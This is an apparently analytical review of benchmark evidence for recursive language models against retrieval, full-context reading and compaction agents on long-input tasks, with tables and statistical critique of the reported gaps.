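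"At most" is needed because the formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. Partial credit on OOLONG and F1 on OOLONG-Pairs allow scores in between, which usually vary less. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is a more serious problem for OOLONG. To save compute, Bertsch and colleagues made only two input files for each dataset at each length and wrote 25 questions about each file. The 50 OOLONG questions at 131,000 tokens therefore come from only two files. If a system mislabels a batch of lines in one file, it can get several of that file's 25 questions wrong.

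If the answers to questions about the same file have a correlation of even 0.1, the variance is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as large, and the standard error of a score near 50% rises from 7 points to 13. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same dataset, so its 20 tasks probably also come from just one or two files. Reducing the uncertainty substantially would take more files, because more questions about the same ones would barely help.

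## Results against retrieval

Zhang and colleagues compared the RLM with retrieval mainly by testing it against a CodeAct agent with a BM25 search tool. At each step the agent writes its reasoning, then either runs Python or enters a search command, and it can search repeatedly before answering. This makes it more capable than the simplest kind of RAG, which searches only once.

### One benchmark with a retriever

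The main results table lists "CodeAct (+ BM25)" with scores of 22.0 on CodeQA, 51.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, 38.0 on OOLONG and 24.7 on OOLONG-Pairs, but the agent had a retriever only on BrowseComp-Plus. The appendix includes two versions of the agent's prompt, and only the BrowseComp-Plus version has the search command. Zhang and colleagues explain that on the other tasks "there is nothing to index or it all fits in context". The evidence that RLMs beat RAG therefore comes from BrowseComp-Plus alone.

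The paper's reason for not giving the agent a search tool holds for OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where the input fits in GPT-5's window and search would help little with counting. It is less convincing for CodeQA, where a search tool might well have helped. Some CodeQA repositories run to 4.2 million tokens, and the table marks the agent's score as one where runs hit the input limit. That score, 22.0, is below the 25% expected from guessing.

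### How BM25 ranks documents

BM25 gives each document a score for each word of the query and adds the scores up:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

Here f is how many times the word t appears in document d, |d| is the document's length and L is the average document length in the collection. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is larger for rarer words, so a match on "dinengdeng" adds far more to the score than a match on "festival". The parameter k₁ controls how quickly repeated mentions stop adding to the score, and b controls how heavily the formula penalizes long documents (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*).

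With the common defaults of k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, one mention of a word in a document of average length scores 1 × IDF. Ten mentions in a document ten times as long score 1.34 × IDF, even though the word makes up the same share of the text. Long documents therefore tend to rank higher just because they are long. With b = 1, the two documents score the same.

A dense retriever compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The stew question from BrowseComp-Plus mentions "a salty and intense condiment", which a dense retriever could match to an article about bagoong even if the article never used those words. BM25 could find that article only if the agent searched for "bagoong", as GPT-5 did in its run as an RLM. A dense retriever can lose exact names, dates and scores because one list of numbers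 represents a whole document.

ColBERT, an earlier model by Khattab, keeps a separate list of numbers for each token and scores a document by how well its best-matching tokens fit each token of the query.

### The main result

With GPT-5, the RLM answered 91.3% of the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 51.0% for the BM25 agent. The RLM also led with Qwen3-Coder, by 44.7% to 12.7%. The standard error of each difference is about 5 percentage points, so gaps of 40 and 32 points are very unlikely to be due to chance.

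Zhang and colleagues often saw the RLM's root model filter its input with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Both systems were therefore largely looking for words, and better keyword ranking doesn't explain the RLM's lead. The RLM could do more with what it found, such as printing the surrounding text, changing the search method or sending a whole document to a sub-call. The CodeAct agent could also run Python, but according to its prompt, the code runs in a fresh environment and has to include any data it needs. That code apparently couldn't access the 1,000 documents, which the agent could reach only through the search command. Sub-calls contributed little here, since the RLM without them scored 88.0% with GPT-5 and 46.0% with Qwen3-Coder.

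The prompts also encourage different amounts of effort. The RLM is told to look through the entire input before answering, while the CodeAct agent is told to be careful about filling its window and may answer simple questions straight away. Persistence helps on this benchmark. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 23 searches per question with a BM25 tool, while the two models that averaged fewer than two searches never scored above about 10% with any retriever.

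The compaction agent's result also suggests that the BM25 agent was a weak baseline. With GPT-5, the compaction agent scored 70.5% by summarizing the documents as it read them, without a search tool.

### Growing the number of documents

In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues used 20 of the 150 questions and varied the number of documents up to 1,000. They added two retrieval systems. One was a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching with BM25 but can't run code. The other was classic RAG, in which BM25 first fetches documents for the question and GPT-5 then reads them.

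With 1,000 documents, the RLM answered all 20 questions correctly, and the version without sub-calls answered 18. Zhang and colleagues show the other results only in a chart, where scores drop as the collection grows for systems that make a single pass through the documents, and drop less for the ReAct agent. *Breaking the Context Window*, a blog post by the software vendor Maxim AI, gives approximate scores at 1,000 documents: 80% for the ReAct agent, 60% for classic RAG and 40% for GPT-5 reading whatever fits in its window.

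The RLM's score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with any true accuracy above roughly 86%, since a system with that accuracy has about a 5% chance of getting 20 questions in a row right. On the full set of 150 questions, the same kind of RLM scored 91.3%, and a system with that accuracy would get all 20 right about one time in six.

If Maxim AI's figures are right, the RLM correctly answered every question that classic RAG did, plus eight more. Two equally good systems would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. The RLM led the ReAct agent by only four questions, and equally good systems would split four questions that unevenly one time in eight. So the test is good evidence that the RLM beats searching once with BM25, but only weak evidence that it beats searching repeatedly.

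This was also the task least suited to classic RAG, because no single search covers all the clues in a question. Chen and colleagues searched the full collection of about 100,000 documents using the whole question as the query. The top five results contained only 1.2% of the evidence with BM25 and 14.5% with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

The ReAct agent scored about 80%, against 51% for the CodeAct agent, even though it had the same model and ranking formula and fewer tools. An agent with a true accuracy of 51% would get 16 or more out of 20 less than 1% of the time. Maxim AI's number is approximate and the two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the CodeAct set-up, and not only BM25, seems to have lowered retrieval's score in the main result.

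### Larger collections and better search

The RLM and the BM25 agent had the same 1,000 documents for each question, so the sampling didn't directly favor either one. But the sampling made search easier, so retrieval scores were probably higher than they would have been on the full benchmark.

Scores were not higher with a much smaller collection. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5 searched all 100,195 documents with BM25 and answered 55.9% of 830 questions correctly. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the CodeAct agent scored 51.0% with a collection a hundredth of the size. Some of this comes from reasoning effort, which was high in the first test and medium in the second. For OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, going from medium to high added about 5 points with BM25. A similar gain for GPT-5 would account for the difference between the two scores, but it would not explain why the smaller collection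 didn't help.

GPT-5's score rose to 70.1% when Qwen3-Embedding-8B replaced BM25. Retrieval was still restricted, because documents averaged nearly 8,000 tokens and each search returned only the first 512 tokens of five documents. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents known to contain the answer had it in their first 512 tokens. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open full documents as well as search, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

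| Work | Model and search method | Documents | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5, CodeAct with BM25 | 1,000 | 51.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5, RLM | 1,000 | 91.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5, BM25 | 100,195 | 55.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 100,195 | 70.1 |
| Meng and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, BM25 on whole documents | 100,195 | 25.9 |
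| Meng and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Embedding-8B on whole documents | 100,195 | 42.1 |
| Meng and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, BM25 on passages | 100,195 | 57.2 |
| Meng and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, BM25 on passages, then a re-ranker | 100,195 | 68.9 |

Splitting documents into short passages can improve BM25 enough to beat a dense retriever. Meng and colleagues changed only the search method and used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout. The model scored 25.9% with default BM25 on whole documents. It scored 57.2% with the same formula on passages of at most 250 words, which largely remove the problem with document length. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B on the passages, it scored only 41.7%. The agents tended to write queries as people do for web search engines, using keywords and quoted phrases such as "90+7" attendance 61700, which BM25 handles well.

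Adding a re-ranker, a second model that re-scores the top 50 passages before any reach the agent, raised the score to 68.9%. Better search therefore added 43 points with the same model answering the questions. The RLM's lead over its BM25 agent is about the same size. Search tools described as "BM25" evidently range from very poor to good.

Newer models don't always score higher in these tests. Meng and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and it scored 45.1%. On 354 of the 830 questions, it kept searching until it reached the 100-step limit, and each of those counted as wrong. It answered about 79% of the remaining questions correctly, though these were probably easier.

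By mid-2026, researchers had retrievers built for agents. One is AgentIR-4B, which embeds the agent's reasoning together with its query so that the search can reflect the purpose of the query. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) uses retrievers including AgentIR-4B, BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B on BrowseComp-Plus.

In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) combined a retriever of this kind with a ColBERT-style re-ranker in November. Their system fetches 300 passages for each query, keeps the best ten and shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each. The agent can then request more of the text around a snippet. They compared it with two other open-source search systems, using GPT-5.4 and two open models on three benchmarks, including the full BrowseComp-Plus. It had the highest accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Retrieval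 systems have clearly improved since the one that the RLM beat.

No test in this group gives an RLM and a strong retriever the same questions, documents and model. GPT-5 with dense retrieval scored 70.1% on the full collection, and GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when Chen and colleagues gave it the right documents. As a rough estimate, a well-built search agent would probably score between those two figures on the easier 1,000-document version, much closer to the RLM's 91.3% than to the 51.0% in the main table.

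### Retrieval on questions that need every document

In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (September 2026) published a broader head-to-head test. They compared their own system, R3Con, with nine others, including the RLM and four retrieval systems, so they had no obvious reason to favor the RLM over retrieval or the reverse. They ran the official RLM software. Every system used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The retrieval systems also used an OpenAI embedding model, so this time the RLM was compared with search based on meaning.

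HippoRAG2 and LinearRAG build graphs that link the people, places and things mentioned in the documents, then follow those links to find passages. RAPTOR groups related passages, summarizes each group, then summarizes the summaries, and searches all the levels together. A-RAG is an agent with keyword search, semantic search and a tool for reading passages in full, so it is the most similar of the four to the search agents above.

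The questions came from two benchmarks, CorpusQA and Loong. CorpusQA has questions about collections of hundreds of documents in education, finance and real estate. One task is to rank all the companies in a set of filings by how much their sources of cash flow vary. Loong has questions about academic papers, financial reports and legal cases. Theologitis and colleagues used the version of CorpusQA with a million tokens per question, and Loong inputs of 50,000 to 250,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers, and on Loong only a perfect grade counted as correct.

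| System | CorpusQA (%) | Loong, all questions (%) | Loong, fact in one document (%) | Loong, chain of reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLM | 27.4 | 29.0 | 61.1 | 19.7 |
| RAPTOR | 12.1 | 12.1 | 51.3 | 2.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 46.7 | 0.3 |
| A-RAG | 10.3 | 9.6 | 35.0 | 1.3 |
| LinearRAG | 9.4 | 6.0 | 32.5 | 0.6 |

The RLM scored more than twice as high as the best retrieval system on both benchmarks. Its 15-point lead over RAPTOR on CorpusQA is about five standard errors. This is the best evidence so far that an RLM can beat retrieval with embeddings, and it doesn't rely on Zhang and colleagues' choice of tasks.

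The RLM's lead over retrieval depends heavily on the question. When the answer was in a single document, RAPTOR came within 10 points of the RLM, or roughly two standard errors. When the question required following a chain of facts across documents, none of the retrieval systems got more than about 2% right. On CorpusQA, the lead came mostly from finance questions, where the RLM scored 37.6% and RAPTOR 11.1%. HippoRAG2 and the RLM effectively tied on real estate questions, with scores of 21.0% and 20.5%.

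RAPTOR's settings help explain this. It gives the model the 20 top-ranked pieces of text, each up to about 2,000 tokens long, for a total of at most about 40,000 tokens, or 4% of a CorpusQA collection. That isn't enough to answer a question about all the companies, however good the ranking is. Theologitis and colleagues enlarged the pieces from RAPTOR's original 100 tokens to about 2,000 because the smaller size would have required thousands of summaries per question. They gave HippoRAG2 pieces of about 8,000 tokens on CorpusQA for a similar reason. Smaller pieces might have improved retrieval on the single-document questions but would have helped little on the rest.

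The RLM beat retrieval, but two other systems beat the RLM on CorpusQA. StructRAG, which isn't a retrieval system despite its name, scored 50.8%. It picks a format that suits the question, such as a table or a graph, and converts every document into it before answering. R3Con scored 70.6%. It summarizes what each document contributes to the question, repeats this with the other summaries as context, and extracts the relevant facts into a structure that a coding agent can query. Both systems always go through every document, whereas an RLM does so only if its root model decides to. On Loong, R3Con again scored highest, at 37.4%, but StructRAG scored 23.7%, below the RLM.

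### When an index has the advantage

An RLM starts each question with the raw text and keeps nothing from the questions before it. A retrieval system does much of its work once, when it builds the index, and every later question benefits. Suppose the index costs I to build, answering a question with it costs r, and answering the same question with an RLM costs s. If s is larger than r, the index is cheaper after N questions when

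N > I / (s − r)

For BM25, I is tiny because building the index only involves counting words. It is much larger for HippoRAG2, which has a language model extract facts from every passage. HippoRAG2 cost more to run than R3Con in tests by Theologitis and colleagues, but those tests used a fresh collection for each question, which is the worst case for an index. A company whose staff ask thousands of questions about the same manuals could build one index and reuse it. Theologitis and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off for R3Con, which also starts over with every question, but argue that a general-purpose index may leave out what a particular question needs.

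An index is also better suited to large collections. In the stew example, GPT-5's keyword scan of 8.3 million tokens took 0.16 seconds. The full BrowseComp-Plus collection has about 786 million tokens, so a similar scan would take perhaps 15 seconds, which is slow but workable. The lack of ranking is a bigger problem, because the scan returned the first five matches for each keyword in file order. This worked with 1,000 documents, but among 100,000 the first five mentions of "festival" would almost certainly be useless, and the root model would have to write its own ranking code or search for much rarer words. Vuong and colleagues ran their indexed search on a collection of 553 million documents, where scanning everything for each query would be impractical.

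Index search gets worse as a collection grows, but slowly. Chen and colleagues added web pages to BrowseComp-Plus until it held 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times its original size, though they describe the increase as tenfold. The share of the evidence found in Qwen3-Embedding-8B's top 1,000 results fell from 76.7% to 64.2%.

An RLM can also use an index, since its code can call a search tool as a function. In a small personal experiment described in *Recursive Language Models reduce context rot and 2.5× accuracy on BrowseComp‑Plus*, tangbyron gave an RLM and a ReAct agent the same BM25 tool, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. The ReAct agent put every search result into its own context window, up to 77,000 tokens over 15 rounds, while the RLM had sub-calls read and summarize the results. The RLM reached 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for the ReAct agent, but took 2.6 times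 as long to answer. When Chen and colleagues gave the same model an ordinary search loop, it scored 15.5% with BM25 and 33.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

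## Results against reading the whole input, as the input grows

Putting the whole input in the model's context window is simpler than search or an RLM because it needs no tools. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder this way, as base models, and then as RLMs on the same questions.

| Benchmark | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | RLM with GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder alone | RLM with Qwen3-Coder |
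|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 56.5 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 0.1 | 23.1 |

The May 2026 revision has 56.0 instead of 56.5 for the RLM with GPT-5 on OOLONG. The two scores of 0.1 were 0.04 and 0.06 in the first version, before the team started rounding nonzero scores up to at least 0.1.

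The RLM leads in all eight comparisons, but for different reasons. All of the BrowseComp-Plus inputs and some of the CodeQA inputs were too long for the base models. Only OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs compare an RLM with a model that processed every input in full.

Neither base model had a million-token window. GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens of input, and *Context As An External Variable* gives Qwen3-Coder's window as 256,000 tokens. Alibaba has described a way to extend Qwen3-Coder's window to about a million tokens, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention using it. The main results therefore can't show that RLMs beat million-token context windows.

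### Inputs that did not fit

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus, and the 91-point gap mostly reflects a rule that an oversized input counts as a failure. The shortest input is about 22 times longer than GPT-5 accepts, so it could not attempt any question, and its score doesn't measure how well it reads. The results table lists no cost for these runs. A model with a million-token window would also have scored zero. In the smaller test with growing document counts, GPT-5 read whatever fit and answered roughly 40% of the questions when given 1,000 documents.

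Some of CodeQA's 50 repositories fit within GPT-5's context limit, but perhaps half did not. The median repository has 167,000 words, or about 223,000 tokens at the usual rate for prose. Code tends to need more tokens per word, so the median is probably close to the limit or over it.

GPT-5's score of 24% is 12 right answers out of 50, and the wrong answers may include repositories that were too long for it to read. If 25 repositories were too long and each counted as a wrong answer, GPT-5 got 12 of the other 25 questions right, an accuracy of 48% on inputs it could read. That is still below the RLM's 62%, but with only 25 questions the standard error is 10 points, and the RLM's score on those 25 could be higher or lower than its average.

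The other systems' scores also suggest that the main problem was fitting the repository into the context window. With GPT-5, the base model and the two versions of CodeAct, which put the repository straight into the window, scored 22–24%. The compaction agent and the two versions of the RLM, which can take a repository of any length, scored 58–62%. With Qwen3-Coder, the ranges were 20–26% and 50–66%. Any method of handling an oversized repository seems to recover most of the difference.

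### Inputs that fit

An OOLONG file of 131,000 tokens takes up about half of either model's context window. At this length, the RLM outscores the base model by 12.5 points with GPT-5 and 12 points with Qwen3-Coder. Zhang and colleagues report these leads as 28.4% and 33.3%, which are relative to the base model's score (for GPT-5, 56.5 / 44.0 = 1.284), not percentage points.

A 12.5-point lead is about six questions out of 50. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so a lead of that size could easily be chance. Comparing the systems question by question could make the evidence stronger. If the RLM got six questions right that GPT-5 missed, and missed none that GPT-5 got right, two equally good systems would produce a split that one-sided only 3% of the time. If the RLM alone got ten questions right and GPT-5 alone got four, two equally good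 systems would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in a chart covering several baselines. They report that RLMs generally solve the tasks other methods solve and some more, especially with GPT-5. That is closer to the first case, and the lead with Qwen3-Coder also supports it. But the OOLONG questions probably come from only two files, so the main result alone is modest evidence that an RLM counts better than a model reading the input directly.

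On OOLONG-Pairs, the RLM's leads of 58 and 23 points are too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 tasks, but they partly reflect its advantage in writing out long lists.

Zhang's October 2025 blog post had reported a much larger lead on OOLONG. According to Maxim AI, the scores at about 132,000 tokens were 30.2 for GPT-5, 20.3 for GPT-5-mini and 64.7 for an RLM built on GPT-5-mini. The RLM scored more than twice as high as GPT-5 and more than three times as high as GPT-5-mini alone. The comparison with GPT-5-mini is cleaner because the underlying model is the same.

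These October figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's December figures. At nearly the same input length, GPT-5's score rose from 30.2 to 44.0, while the RLM's fell from 64.7 to 56.5 even though its root model had been upgraded to GPT-5. The RLM's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 34.5 points to 12.5.

The choice of questions may explain some of this. In Maxim AI's example from the October test, the model must count how many of the entries from a list of named users belong to the category "entity". Python can pick out those users' entries exactly, leaving only a short list for a language model to label, while a model reading directly has to find them among thousands of lines. The count is also small, so a wrong answer is more likely to be off by one or two and still earn partial credit.

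The paper's 50 tasks also include questions for which code can't narrow the file down first, such as which of two categories is more common. If the October test leaned toward questions about named users, it suited an RLM unusually well. Sampling variation could also explain some of the change. The October result still supports the RLM's lead, but 12.5 points is the safer estimate of that lead at this length.

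### Accuracy as the input grows

To measure the effect of length, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and an RLM built with it on S-NIAH, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, and varied the input length. Inputs ranged from 2^13 tokens (8,192) to 2^18 (262,144) according to the first two versions of the paper, or to 2^20 (1,048,576) according to the May revision.

The May figure could be a correction rather than a new experiment. The caption in the first version already refers to inputs that "do not fit in GPT-5's context window" and adds that the RLM handles them effectively. Since 2^18 tokens just fit within GPT-5's limit of 272,000, the original chart probably included longer inputs.

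GPT-5 does well on S-NIAH, the test with a single planted fact, which leaves an RLM little room to improve on it for inputs that fit in the window. On OOLONG, GPT-5's score is down to 44.0 by 131,000 tokens. On OOLONG-Pairs, it is nearly zero by 32,000 tokens, an eighth of the model's window. This order matches the team's hypothesis that more complex tasks fail at shorter lengths. Bertsch and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, like GPT-5, scored below 50% on OOLONG at 128,000 tokens, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a million tokens.

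GPT-5's sharp drop on OOLONG-Pairs may be partly due to the length of the required answer. The 32,000-token file in the failed Qwen3-Coder run had 8,515 matching pairs, but a file a quarter as long might have only 33 qualifying users and therefore 528 pairs. GPT-5 could plausibly list 528 pairs but is unlikely to list 8,515, even if it reads both files equally well.

The RLM's score also falls as the input grows, but much more slowly. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 58.0 at 32,000 tokens, and *Context As An External Variable* reports a score of about 50 at a million. An 8-point drop is small for 32 times as much text, but with 20 tasks at each length, the uncertainty in that drop is around 30 points either way, so the results are compatible with no decline or a steep one.

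An RLM's accuracy should fall more slowly than a base model's as the input grows. An RLM can cut a file into batches of 100 lines whether the file has 800 lines or 25,000, so each sub-call reads the same amount of text and its accuracy shouldn't depend on the file's length. A base model has to read the whole file at once, so a longer file makes every part of the job harder.

OOLONG's scoring lowers both curves as the input grows, even if a system labels each line just as accurately. A count scores 0.75^|error|, and longer files produce larger errors. The table below assumes that a system labels 99% of lines correctly at every length, that the six categories are equal in size, and that mistakes fall at random, so many cancel out.

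| Length in tokens | Lines | Mislabeled lines | Typical error in a count | Score for that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 131,000 | 3,200 | 32 | 3 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 25,000 | 250 | 9 | 0.08 |

Even without context rot, the score on counting questions would fall from 0.75 to 0.08, and it would fall faster if the mistakes were biased in one direction. The slope of an OOLONG curve therefore exaggerates how much accuracy both GPT-5 and the RLM lose. The gap between the two systems at a given length is more informative.

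Zhang and colleagues found that the RLM consistently scored higher than GPT-5 alone on inputs longer than 2^14 (16,384) tokens, which is around 12,000 words or 400 lines of an OOLONG file. GPT-5 alone did slightly better on shorter inputs, according to the first two versions of the paper.

An RLM could do worse than its base model in these experiments, though the team argues that in theory it never should. The root model could pass the entire input to a copy of itself in one sub-call, which would be the same as reading it directly. But the sub-calls here went to GPT-5-mini, a weaker reader that scored 20.3 on OOLONG in October against GPT-5's 30.2. The root model also can't print a long input and read it, because the software cuts the printout short. And it has to write working code and return the answer in the right form, so it has more ways to fail on a task that GPT-5 could have done in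 one reading.

The crossover at 16,000 tokens was measured with one model on three synthetic tests. It should rise as base models get better at reading and fall as tasks get denser. For a question about a short report or a single contract, the results give no reason to use an RLM.

### How far the tests go into the millions

Reports that the RLM's performance held up at 10 million tokens are based on BrowseComp-Plus, a search task. In the successful run on the stew question, language models read only a few thousand of the 8.3 million tokens. The score of 91.3% shows that GPT-5 can write good searches over a very large text, but not that an RLM can take account of everything in it.

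CodeQA, also a search task in this sense, is the only other benchmark in the main results with inputs over a million tokens, though most of its repositories are far shorter. Zhang and colleagues report one score for all 50 questions, so readers can't see the results for the few largest repositories separately.

The tests on information-dense tasks, which require using the whole text, stop at about a million tokens, and only the GPT-5 series reaches that length. In the main results, which also cover Qwen3-Coder, the longest information-dense input is 131,000 tokens. The evidence on these tasks therefore extends to roughly four times GPT-5's window, compared with 40 times for search tasks.

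Theologitis and colleagues separately tested an RLM on CorpusQA at a million tokens, and it scored only 27.4%. This doesn't contradict the OOLONG-Pairs result, because the model was much smaller than GPT-5 and the questions were different. But it does suggest that using an RLM doesn't guarantee good accuracy on dense questions at this length.

The design allows a dense test at 10 million tokens. An OOLONG file of that length would have about 243,000 lines, or 2,430 sub-calls with batches of 100. In the failed Qwen3-Coder run, eight such batches took 77 seconds one after another. At that speed, a single pass over the larger file would take about six and a half hours, though running the sub-calls in parallel would greatly shorten it. The root model would also have to choose to read every line instead of using a sample or keyword search, which would be much quicker.

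### Million-token models in 2026

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and several newer models accept a million tokens. Developers most often report these models' long-input accuracy on MRCR v2 (multi-round coreference resolution). In the test's hardest common form, the model gets a long conversation containing eight nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and has to reproduce the reply to one of them, say the third. The score depends on how closely its answer matches the original reply.

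*Long Context Benchmarks*, a survey from March 2026, found very different results among models with the same advertised context window. In the table below, the figures for the first three models come from that survey, those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from a later comparison by CodingFleet, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement.

| Model | Input length in tokens | MRCR v2, eight needles (%) |
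|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3 |

Small differences between these scores aren't meaningful, because they come from different test runs and a good result is a little harder to get at the full million tokens than as an average over the range. But the overall change is large. OpenAI's models went from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months. On inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, which GPT-5 could hardly accept, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Willison, a software developer who blogs about new models, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's persistent challenges.

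Progress has been less steady at Anthropic, where Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as its predecessor. CodingFleet attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off in favor of honesty. A newer model with the same window can evidently be worse at this task, so window size alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

MRCR is still a search task with eight needles however long the conversation gets, so in Zhang and colleagues' terms the work is constant. It is harder than S-NIAH because the needles are easy to confuse with one another, but a few lines of Python can find the repeated request and copy out the third reply. On this kind of task, an RLM could gain at most about 4 points over GPT-6 Astra at up to a million tokens, whereas it could have gained more than 60 over GPT-5.4.

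High scores on MRCR don't guarantee high scores on dense tasks, as GPT-5.2 shows. *Long Context Benchmarks* describes the model's needle results as nearly perfect within its 256,000-token window. On OOLONG at about the same length, it left most of the questions unanswered. Figures from Bertsch and colleagues imply that it answered roughly 17% of all the questions correctly, compared with about 37% for the older GPT-5.

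GraphWalks comes closer to a dense task. The input is a long list of links between points in a network, in no useful order. In the harder version, the model has to list every point that is a given number of steps from a starting point, and it may have to go through the whole list again at each step. Agentpedia reports that, in results published by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, a million-token model from mid-2026, scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens of input and 79.4 with a million. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths.

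Both models show context rot on GraphWalks. When the input gets four times longer, the newer one loses about 12 points of accuracy and the older one about 18. GraphWalks isn't a good test for comparing these models with an RLM, though, because a standard search algorithm of about ten lines solves it exactly. A system that can run code should score close to 100 without understanding the text.

Long real-world documents are still difficult for models. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, models have to combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as a professional would when reviewing an insurance claim. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate at 43.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the difficulty probably comes from the medical judgment required, not just the input length.

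OOLONG would be the most direct check, but OpenAI's table of long-context results for GPT-6 Astra includes only MRCR. Astra might do poorly on OOLONG, as GPT-5.2 did, but GPT-5.2's problem was mainly that it didn't attempt the questions, which a developer may be able to fix with training. A proper update of the comparison would test GPT-6 Astra on the same OOLONG files twice, first reading them directly and then running as an RLM. The RLM would also benefit from the better model, which would write the code and answer the sub-calls.

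The gap has therefore narrowed a great deal for search-like tasks of up to a million tokens, and probably less for tasks that use the whole input. Above a million tokens, the original advantage remains for most models. Even Subquadratic's 4-million-token window is too small for the shortest BrowseComp-Plus input.

OpenAI also supplements the context window in its coding tool, Codex. Astra can keep notes when its window fills up and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental replacement for repeated compaction, which can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed.

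## Results against compaction and coding agents

Many developers with a long input would try compaction or a coding agent before an RLM. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode also use compaction when their history gets too long. Zhang and colleagues compared the RLM with a plain compaction agent in the first version of their paper, and added comparisons with OpenCode and Claude Code in May 2026.

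| System | Model | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLM, depth 1 | GPT-5 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Compaction agent | GPT-5 | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | GPT-5 | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, input in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.1 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code, input in a file | Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |

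### Compaction

The compaction agent works through the input in order and summarizes each time its window fills. It splits any document larger than the window into chunks. At the end, the model answers the question from what remains in the window.

In the GPT-5 runs, GPT-5 did only that last step. Using it to summarize millions of tokens would have been extremely expensive, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, write the summaries. GPT-5 therefore worked from a much weaker model's summaries. The RLM also used a cheaper model for its sub-calls, but that model was GPT-5-mini, which is larger than GPT-5-nano.

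The quality of the summaries matters because the agent summarizes so often. A collection of 8.3 million tokens fills a 272,000-token window about 30 times, so a clue in the first few documents has to survive about 30 rounds of summarizing. If each round has a 99% chance of keeping the clue, it survives all 30 about 74% of the time, compared with 40% if the chance per round is 97%.

With GPT-5, the RLM beat the compaction agent by 20.8 points on BrowseComp-Plus. That is nearly five standard errors, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it may be due to GPT-5-nano, which wrote the compaction agent's summaries. With Qwen3-Coder, which wrote its own summaries, the RLM scored 44.7 and the compaction agent 38.0. That lead is only slightly more than one standard error, although compaction cost over ten times as much per question. Qwen3-Coder is also worse than GPT-5 at running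 an RLM, so the smaller lead may not be due only to the change of summarizer.

On OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, the GPT-5 agent probably never summarized anything. It compacts only when its window is full, and the inputs fill about half of GPT-5's window on OOLONG and an eighth on OOLONG-Pairs. Its scores of 46.0 and 0.1 are close to the 44.0 and 0.1 that GPT-5 got by reading the input directly, and its costs are similar. These two results therefore mostly repeat the comparison with the base model. Only CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus test compaction, and on CodeQA the RLM leads by two questions.

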